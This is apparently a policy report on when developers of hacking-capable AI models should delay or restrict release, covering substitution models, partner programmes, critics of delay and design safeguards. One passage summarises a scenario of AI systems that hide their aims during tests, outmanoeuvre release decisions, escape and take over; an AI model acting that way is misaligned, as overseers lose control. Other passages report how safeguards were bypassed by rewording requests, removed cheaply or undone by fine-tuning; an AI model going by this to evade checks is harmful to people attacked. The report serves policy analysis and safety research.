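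Epoch AI's estimate of a year or less is for a later stage, when somebody can run a comparable model at home and no outside company sees the requests. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, models that hack as well as Mythos Preview could run on a single consumer chip by about April 2027. That date is an extrapolation from general tests, and small models may be worse at the long chains of steps that hacking needs.

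Most attackers do not have to wait that long, because they can rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the open model. The host could monitor them, but Ament, Edelman and Barry met no refusals from any provider, including Z.ai, when they used GLM-5.3 to attack their own copies of Firefox (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could do the same.

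### Who finds a substitute first?

The lag between two models is a poor guide to when a particular group will be able to use the later one, so Commey models the groups separately. While the original model is restricted, skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, and so can the many defenders whom the developer has not chosen as partners. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one stays the same from month to month, so the average wait is one divided by the group's rate of success. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for skilled attackers (*λS*) and 0.70 for defenders (*λD*), which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

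Each rate is the sum of the rates for several routes, including theft, leaks, distillation, independent development, access bought through a middleman and a release by another company. Closing one route removes only that route's share of the total. If theft accounted for 0.20 of the attackers' 0.95, for example, perfect security against theft would lengthen their average wait from about 13 months to 16.

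Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. With a discount rate *ρ*, the total for a group with rate *λ* is

*λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))*

This total increases with *λ*, so restriction gives skilled attackers longer discounted access than defenders exactly when *λS* is greater than *λD*. The discount rate *ρ* affects the size of the advantage but not who has it. With Commey's baseline *ρ* of 0.35, skilled attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders get 1.90. Somebody who had the capability from the start would get 2.86.

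There are good reasons to think attackers often find substitutes faster. They can steal or buy access illegally, while a hospital or a volunteer programmer usually has to wait for an approved product. In the model, a group also searches harder when it expects to gain more. But nobody has measured *λS* or *λD*, and defenders could be faster when they can easily get the capability from a rival company.

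Commey also assumes that the groups find their substitutes independently, but GLM-5.3 reached everyone on the same day. After a release like that, skilled attackers are ahead only if they already had another substitute or can start using the new model sooner. They may well start sooner if the model is as large as Kimi K3, because running it would take 64 specialised chips, which a government can afford but a small hospital cannot.

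Attackers' finding substitutes faster than defenders does not by itself justify releasing the model. A delay may still keep attackers waiting a year for a model that would have done a great deal of damage in that year. Release can also help attackers more than defenders if a unit of capability is worth much more to attackers. In Commey's example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the capability. After a year, immediate release has still added slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders'.

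The argument for restricting a model is weakest against a state that already has an equally good one. The restriction does not hold that state back, and it may leave that state's targets without a useful tool. It can then be justified only if it stops other people.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Under a defender-first window, chosen defenders get the model at once and the public gets it later. They benefit from being first only if they have put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calls the defenders' rate of finishing *μ* and the length of the window *τ*. The probability that they finish in time is

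*μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))*

The formula comes from multiplying the probability that defenders finish at each moment *t* by the probability, *e^(−λS t)*, that attackers have not yet finished, then summing over the window. The first factor in the result is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

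Commey's baseline for *μ* is 2.5 a year, so the chosen defenders need 4.8 months on average. With *λS* at 0.95 and a window of a third of a year, the first factor is 2.5 divided by 3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 1 minus *e^(−1.15)*, or 0.68. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 50%. The table shows other cases calculated with the same formula.

| Defenders' rate *μ* | Attackers' rate *λS* | Window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
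|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 4 months | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | No end | 72% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 4 months | 72% |
| 2.5 | 0.475 | 4 months | 53% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Extending the window from four months to a year is well worth it here, but a longer wait adds almost nothing, because in 28% of cases attackers find a substitute before defenders finish, however long the developer waits. Doubling the defenders' speed with a four-month window raises the chance that they finish in time slightly more than tripling the window does. Halving the rate at which attackers find substitutes, for example through much better security against theft, raises that chance by only three percentage points with a four-month window, because the public release is then a greater constraint on defenders than the attackers are.

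In the last row, defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months. The window is nearly useless even though it lasts a year, and extending it could not raise the chance above one in nine.

Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks, a very short window of this kind. At Commey's baseline rates, its partners would have had about a 9% chance of finishing in that time. Those rates are optimistic for open-source software. When November began, maintainers in Project Glasswing had patched at most about 40% of the flaws reported by late May, so a rate of 1.1 a year or less seems more realistic. At such rates, the chance of finishing within a four-month window falls to 27% or lower.

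The formula treats all of a defender's work as a single task that is either finished in time or not. But a bank might patch its most exposed systems in the first week and the rest over a year, so even a short window can do some good. In other respects the formula is too optimistic, since it leaves out faulty patches and partners who leak the model.

### Attackers who have no substitute

Most people who might misuse a hacking model are not spies or professional criminals. They can't steal a model or train one, and they may not have the contacts to buy access. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute until somebody releases an open model, so if a developer releases a model it had restricted, nearly all of that model's capability is new to them.

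In Commey's model, the share of the capability that immediate release adds for a group after a time *t* equals the probability that the group would still have had no substitute, *e^(−λt)*. These are the results after one year at the baseline rates, if the released model is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39% |
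| Defenders without early access | 50% | 50% |
| Unskilled attackers | Almost none | Almost 100% |

The third row can easily reverse the advantage that release seems to give defenders in the first two. Suppose that a given amount of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in those of skilled attackers. Release then has a net advantage of 11 points, which disappears if unskilled attackers as a group do more than about a ninth as much harm as skilled attackers would with the same capability. This calculation ignores the fact that the weights can't be recalled, which makes release look worse still. A delay may therefore be worthwhile even if it hardly affects the most dangerous attackers.

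How much harm unskilled people could do depends on how much of the work a model does for them. Ament and colleagues designed their Firefox experiment to imitate an attacker with little skill and few resources. They looked at the period after Mozilla publishes a fix in its code but before users receive it. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, but this used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a restricted model. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six successive Firefox versions, taking less than two days and about $1,000 for each.

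However, the researchers had some skill themselves. They spent more than $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic test environment, and about the same again on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October after the researchers reported it. The experiment is good evidence that open models have made such attacks much cheaper, but weaker evidence that a complete beginner could carry one out.

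By early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) summarises the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, victims may not have noticed yet, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

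Safeguards on an open model might still stop some of these people. A skilled attacker can remove the safeguards, at a price Vonk puts at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, but somebody acting on a whim may not bother. Commey's baseline assumes that such safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse while making the model 13% less useful to defenders. GLM-5.3's safeguards are probably less effective, because Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their tests with simple techniques. These percentages are not directly comparable with Commey's, since some people give up after one refusal and others never try.

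### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of each over time and subtracting the harm. In the model, harm grows disproportionately as the gap between what attackers and defenders can do widens, and publishing weights carries an extra penalty because nobody can recall them. Commey repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, such as the amount of casual misuse and the speed at which each side finds substitutes.

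| Policy | What the developer does | Score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Never publishes the weights | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Gives chosen defenders the model, then publishes the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Publishes at once, with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Publishes at once, with hardly any safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

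The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are forms of controlled access, since neither company has published the weights of these models. The 18% figure for controlled access is a share of the combinations of numbers that Commey selected for illustration. There is no evidence that these combinations are equally likely, so the figure is not the probability that the companies chose the right policy.

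The results depend heavily on the range of numbers Commey uses. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations with a narrow range and in 32.3% with a wide one, where it nearly ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The defender-first window wins 642 of the 2,048 combinations, but it leads by less than 0.01 in 118 of those, while the typical winner leads by 0.227. The best window at the baseline is 1.72 years, but this is not a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

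The directions of the effects are more informative than the percentages. Controlled access wins only 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse, and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It wins about half as often when attackers find substitutes fastest as when they find them slowest. Safeguarded open weights do much better when many independent defenders each contribute something that a few large companies could not, such as knowledge of an obscure program. The assumed benefits of openness matter at least as much as these factors. As Commey raises them from the low end of the range to the high end, controlled access's share of wins drops from 31.5% to 6.5%.

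Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure before using the paper's model to guide a real decision, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how many attackers are dangerous only once a model is public. A developer sharing a model with selected partners could start by measuring the time between a partner receiving it and the partner's users installing a tested patch.

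## When can a delay do more harm than good?

A delay also affects people other than attackers and defenders. While outsiders wait, the company that built the model keeps using it, and everyone else has to judge a technology they cannot try. Critics have argued, for different reasons, that holding a model back can leave the world less safe or less fair.

### The gap between a company and the public

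The mid-2026 AI Futures Notes essay *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends that a company delay a release only if it also slows its own development and internal use. Otherwise its staff keep using the model to build a better one, and the company gets further ahead of what the public has seen.

The essay is mainly about AI systems that could seize power, either for goals nobody gave them or on behalf of a few people. Suppose a company lets a model do most of its AI research, and the model builds a stronger successor. If the first model has the wrong goals, the successor probably will too. Testing the successor before release is then too late, because a system that capable may hide its aims during the tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape from the company's computers. In *AI 2027*, the essay's fictional example, a system that has taken over a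 company's research builds a superintelligent one, and company and government leaders soon defer to it. Nobody acts in time, partly because the models available to the public are months behind.

Earlier release would give more people access to new capabilities, let outside researchers study them, and make each advance less of a shock. If a company holds back a year of advances and then releases them together, society has to adjust to all of them at once. According to the essay, sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, probably brings little of this benefit.

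The essay concedes that delaying the first models that could help somebody cause a catastrophe probably lowers the risk of misuse by people for some weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, since public use reveals dangers and lets more defenders prepare. The essay predicts that delay will be harmful in the longer run, because the worst weapons may come from far more advanced AI, and society will cope better with those if it has had practice. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking. But a public model can refuse dangerous questions about biology without depriving many defenders, so a company can hold back that one capability and release the rest.

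Besides any help it gives criminals, releasing a model publicly also helps competitors, who can use it to speed up their own AI research or train their models on its answers. More powerful systems then arrive sooner, and the leading developer has less room for caution. According to the essay, this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but the benefits probably outweigh it.

The objection is strongest against withholding a whole model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, which has most of the same general skill. The essay counts Mythos as still unreleased after four months, which is accurate for its hacking ability but overstates how far the public lagged behind in everything else. OpenAI came closer to what the essay recommends when it handled Astra in August, because it also paused much of its own work on the model.

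How much the gap matters depends on how much the model speeds up a company's research while its competitors don't have it. If the model doubles the speed, a four-month delay gives the company four extra months of progress. If it adds 10%, the company gains about 12 days. The objection will therefore become stronger as AI does more of the research. It also applies to laws whose requirements take effect only when a company releases a model, since these can delay the release without slowing the company's internal work.

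### One chokepoint or many defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that restricting a model may help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they object to relying on restriction, because it would leave society with no other defense if a new technique made powerful models cheap to train.

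Controls on nuclear weapons have needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, expect controls on AI to gain only a little time and to become more intrusive if they stay in place. A government that wanted more than a few months of delay would have to control open weights, then ordinary customers' access to capable models, and perhaps then what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

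Under one definition, a government measure is "extraordinary" to the extent that it rests on predicted harm, burdens people who have not caused the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US export order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 scores high on all three. Anthropic's decision in April was a company's choice about its own product, so the worry about government power hardly applies.

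History only partly supports the fear that governments' powers of control and surveillance keep growing. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also gave up most of its controls on encryption, although that took decades. But terrorism with dynamite helped bring about lasting surveillance by the FBI.

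The case for resilience draws on how people dealt with earlier threats to computers. Nobody restricted access to the internet when malicious programs began spreading across it. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and got better at patching. Free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have long found far more flaws than a person could. These tools mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful. Fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage.

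The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer finds places where a program fails, but a skilled person still has to turn a failure into an attack. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning failures into attacks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should limit a technology's spread, at least to terrorists and small hostile states, if it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. According to the paper, restriction is debatable if the technology favours attackers but the harm stays local, and everyone should have the technology if it favours defenders.

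Hendrycks and colleagues place AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the last group. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water systems often run software with known flaws for years because operators can't stop the machinery to update it, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defenders do better with browsers such as Chrome, which get frequent updates. They also point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite limited expertise. Similar groups might do far more damage with step-by-step help.

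Slow patching is a good reason to fear attacks on infrastructure, but a short delay would do little to prevent them. Releasing a model five months late doesn't protect a pumping station that waits ten years for an update. The station would need either a restriction that lasts for years, which nobody has shown how to enforce, or a defence that works without the patch, such as disconnecting the machinery from the internet. Restriction is more useful in biology, where protection also takes years but an attacker has more to learn. Even there, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather intervene later in the process, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

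Much of this dispute is about whether a restriction holds in practice for as long as the slowest important defenders need to prepare. If it doesn't, it can only support other defences, and the record on building those is discouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. The US government began a programme of free security help for rural hospitals in October (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*), more than six months after the Mythos announcement and about two months after Z.ai published a comparable open model.

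### Learning from use

OpenAI gives a different reason for releasing early, which is to learn from how people use each model. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases models of gradually increasing ability. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI argues that if AI improves in small steps, experience with the current system is the best guide to making the next one safe. People also get time to adapt. Those who expected a sudden leap to human-level AI saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, but those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

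This objection to delay is weaker than it seems, because the same statement says that risks may sometimes outweigh benefits, and that OpenAI might then limit a model to trusted users or release tools it made instead of the model itself. The August delay of Astra followed that policy. The disagreement is therefore about which models are dangerous enough to be exceptions, and what anyone can learn about them without releasing them.

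The economist Joshua Gans has worked out when early use is worth the risk. In the model of Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, two competing technologies may each turn out harmful, and people find out only by using them. With one technology and no further improvements to it, the main idea fits into a short formula. Let *b* be the benefit of using the technology for one period, *d* the harm it does in that period if it is dangerous, and *μ* the probability that it is. Let *ρ* be the weight given to a second period. Using the technology now is worthwhile if

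*b − μd + ρ(1 − μ)b > 0*

The first two terms are the expected benefit and harm in the first period, and the last is the value of learning. If the technology proves dangerous, people stop using it and lose nothing more, and if it proves safe, they get the benefit again. Early use can therefore be worthwhile even when it is expected to do more harm than good in the first period.

The last term disappears if nobody can withdraw the product. The harm then continues even if people learn that the product is dangerous, so the test in both periods is whether *b* exceeds *μd*. This table shows the highest probability of danger at which release is worthwhile, with equal weight on both periods.

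| Harm if dangerous, compared with the benefit | Product that can be withdrawn | Product that cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 50% |
| 10 times | 18% | 10% |
| 100 times | 2% | 1% |

Gans considers harms only up to about twice the benefit of one improvement, so the last two rows go well beyond the original. They show that learning can justify some extra risk, but not much when the possible harm is enormous and the trial is as long as the period it informs. A trial is worth more when it is short compared with that period. If the second period counts for ten times as much as the first, even the product in the last row is worth trying up to a 10% chance of danger, provided the company can withdraw it. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has released. But withdrawing a model does not undo a break-in or a pandemic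 that it has already helped to cause.

Gans also shows how little a small trial may teach. If people use a technology on a fraction *I* of its full scale and no harm appears, the probability that it is dangerous falls from *μ* to

*μ(1 − I) / (1 − μI)*

If the probability of harm starts at 30%, a trial at a tenth of full scale that reveals none lowers it only to 28%. A trial at half scale lowers it to 18%, and one at full scale lowers it to zero, on the assumption that full use always exposes a harm. A partner programme would reveal less misuse than the formula suggests, because the developer chooses partners who are unlikely to attack anyone. Anthropic could learn from Glasswing how fast maintainers repair flaws, but not what criminals would do with the model. OpenAI's argument is strongest on misuse. For example, OpenAI could not fully test its fears that GPT-2 would be widely abused until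 people had the model.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a more cautious answer in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* by assuming instead that people can learn about the risks over time, even without using the technology widely. They find that adoption should then start slowly and speed up later. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Part of the reasoning, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains, is that changing course is easier before many industries depend on a technology.

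In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that faster adoption is generally better when harms come to light only through use, especially when people can reverse it. But reversal can be hard even without a disaster. One of Gans's own examples is the light-water nuclear reactor, which engineers developed for submarines. That head start helped it dominate civilian power, although heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer.

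Both kinds of learning matter for a hacking model. Developers can measure how well it builds exploits without releasing it, and maintainers can write patches during the delay. But only wider use shows how many people will misuse the model and how often the safeguards fail. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The formula above suggests that these experiments must include a deliberate search for harm, for example by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards, because a small group of ordinary users may never run into any.

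Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. A company facing liability has a reason to weigh possible harm before release and to change course as evidence arrives. Liability works less well for hacking, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. It could also lead a company to keep a model from the public while still using it freely internally, according to AI Futures Notes.

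### Defenders left outside

A delay that gives some defenders a model early leaves others to face the same attackers without it. Anthropic named 11 other organisations as launch partners for Glasswing, all based in the United States. One was a bank, JPMorganChase, and none was a hospital. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), only organisations on an approved list could use the model on Amazon's cloud service, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for open-source maintainers.

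People outside the programme soon asked to join. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Sha Edathumparampil, the technology chief of a large hospital group in Florida, who wanted hospitals to work directly with the AI companies. Within ten days of the announcement, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs pressed Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). While officials were still negotiating for access, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to secure their systems against a threat "about which not much is known", ThePrint reported.

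The best defence of this arrangement is that most organisations run software written by somebody else. A small hospital could not repair a flaw it found in Windows, but if Microsoft finds and patches the flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. Giving the first places to companies with the most users is then a sensible way to protect everyone, including those left out.

That defence covers only shared software. A payment company writes much of its own code, which Microsoft will not search for flaws. Hospitals also depend on specialised medical devices, and power companies on unusual control systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos may be dangerous in such fields when used by anyone with the right expertise. Fifty companies, however well chosen, do not have all of that expertise, so the article calls for wider access for academic researchers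 and specialists. The harm to an excluded organisation therefore depends on what share of its serious flaws is in software that a partner maintains. Nobody has published that figure for hospitals or for banks in poorer countries.

Anthropic responded to some of the criticism. It added healthcare organisations and foreign partners in June. After a member of Congress asked it to reconsider its confidentiality terms, it also loosened them so that partners could share what they learned with outsiders. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*, Anthropic said the partners themselves had wanted confidentiality at first. Shared warnings help organisations without access only if those organisations have staff who can act on them.

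Ten days after the expansion, the US government overrode Anthropic's choices with an export order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody claimed to have got around the safeguards. *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that India lost access just after gaining it through Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost access. Security experts urged the government to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). When the government eased it two weeks later, "trusted" American firms got access first (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*).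 During those weeks, access depended more on nationality than on how much harm an attack would do.

Wider access can also endanger the organisations that want it. Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share warnings about attacks, compared Mythos with Cobalt Strike, a program that security teams use to simulate break-ins. Criminals have used Cobalt Strike against hospitals and others since 2012, and TechTarget reports that a joint effort to stop them made real progress only in 2023. A hospital may therefore reasonably want access for itself and strict limits on everyone else. Free help from a trusted organisation that already has the model would reduce this conflict, because the hospital would get the repairs without creating another set of accounts for criminals to steal.

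### Publicity and market power

Mythos Preview raised the same suspicion of a publicity stunt as GPT-2 had. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), attributes some of the alarm to a deliberate publicity campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. It adds that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, since they can employ thousands of skilled people. In CEPA's view, Mythos mainly makes finding and exploiting flaws cheaper.

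Lower cost is dangerous in itself, however, because it helps a small gang far more than an agency that already employs thousands of hackers.

People with no stake in the launch should judge whether the danger was exaggerated. Results from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI make it unlikely that the warning was purely a publicity stunt. They can't show that Anthropic ignored the commercial benefits, since a warning can be both accurate and profitable. Schneier on Security treats the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness, but objects that a private company is deciding on its own which critical systems to protect first.

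The financial evidence is less clear than the evidence from independent tests. Besides the credits for using the model, Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost the company less than their face value because it supplies the service itself, and they introduce large organisations to its most expensive product. But the company also gave up two months of public sales before Fable 5, and a competitor could have used that time to win those customers.

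The charge about market power does not depend on exaggeration. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they could use Mythos Preview while smaller competitors could not. The longer such a head start lasts, the more customers they can win from those competitors. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that people could draw the wrong lessons from the panic and let control of AI become more concentrated. Evidence for the charge would be partners gaining customers because of their early access, or Anthropic refusing qualified applicants who compete with it. The known cases of exclusion do not establish either.

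To support its charge of regulatory capture, CEPA would need evidence that the rules Anthropic wants burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself. The government's first major intervention, the June export order, burdened Anthropic more. It shut down the company's two best models three days after Anthropic had begun selling one of them to the public.

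## How can product design favour beneficial uses?

Holding back a whole model deprives everyone of it, including people who want help with a spreadsheet. A developer can often release a model sooner by designing the product to make beneficial uses easy and destructive ones hard. It can do this when choosing training data, teaching the model how to answer, screening requests, or deciding what sort of tool to build around the model.

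Designing for beneficial uses is cheapest early on. Fixing an error after release costs 30 times as much as fixing it in the design phase, according to a 2002 US government report cited in the Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms Through Design* (2024). But designers can't foresee every use. The operating system MS-DOS suited the isolated, single-user personal computers of the early 1980s but became unsuitable once people connected their computers to networks.

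### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from its training text, so a developer can try to keep it from learning about a dangerous subject by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without material related to biological weapons.

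The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". In the main part of the training, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents there. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared two filters. The strong filter again removed every such document, 9.4% of the documents in this part. The weaker filter passed them to a classifier, a small AI program that predicts whether a text or request falls in a restricted category, and removed only those it flagged, 5% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

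The researchers then asked the models exam questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall. The filter also removed a good deal of harmless science, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

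A filter is most valuable for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard.

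Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, calculate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining that text may be the main obstacle, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

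Filtering training data probably works only for some capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking also seems hard to filter out because it draws on general coding skill, and a developer cannot leave out the code without ruining the model's ability to program.

### Biological models trained without human viruses

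Filtering training data is already common in specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. Evo 2's developers left out DNA from pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered out viral sequences.

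*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the exclusion had worked in Evo 2. It compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, on a scale where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they rank the mutations perfectly. Evo 2 scored 0.034. After further training on viral data it scored 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had never filtered out viruses. All these scores are low, so the filter had removed a skill that such models had little of even without filtering.

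Nobody had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison possible by training matched models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' score rose by only 0.071. Both kinds of model improved equally on other proteins. Filtering therefore limited viral predictions more as the models grew, without obviously weakening their other abilities.

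In models with 650 million parameters, filtering out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the database, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of filtering out all viral proteins and their close relatives, which make up 4.8%. The effect here is the change in how well the models predict missing parts of a viral protein.

But further training restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. There is some support for controlling the data, because removing one family of viruses mostly affected performance on that family. However, retroviruses accounted for most of the measured loss, so the evidence for other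 families is thin. The tests also measure skill at prediction, and nobody yet knows how that translates into an ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can remove that part before release and keep the complete version for trusted users. A thief who stole the released version would then not get the hazardous knowledge, whereas one who stole Fable's weights would get everything Mythos can do, because the two share the same weights.

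Another weakness of filtering is that outsiders often have to trust the developer's account of it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a July 2026 commentary, warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if its training data is proprietary or under state control.

### Answering at a safe level of detail

Many questions have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the exact electrical specifications for setting off fireworks from a distance. The user might be planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to judge the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse. o3 supplied all the calculations when the question was neutral in tone and refused when the same request sounded more suspicious, so a wrongdoer could get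 the calculations by rewording the request.

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 focused on what the answer contains instead of the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without usable instructions, and declining while suggesting an alternative. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

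In the last part of the training, the model receives a reward for each answer:

*r = h × s*

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, while a general one scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A plain refusal is safe but gets almost no reward because it isn't helpful, so a refusal that includes a useful alternative gets more.

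OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training gave safe answers to ambiguous questions more often and was more helpful overall, although it did slightly worse on some openly malicious requests. In the other, GPT-5 gave safe answers to ambiguous questions 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two products differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole gain.

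The two experimental models were equally safe on 620 questions related to biological weapons, but the one with the new training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the answers that broke the rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

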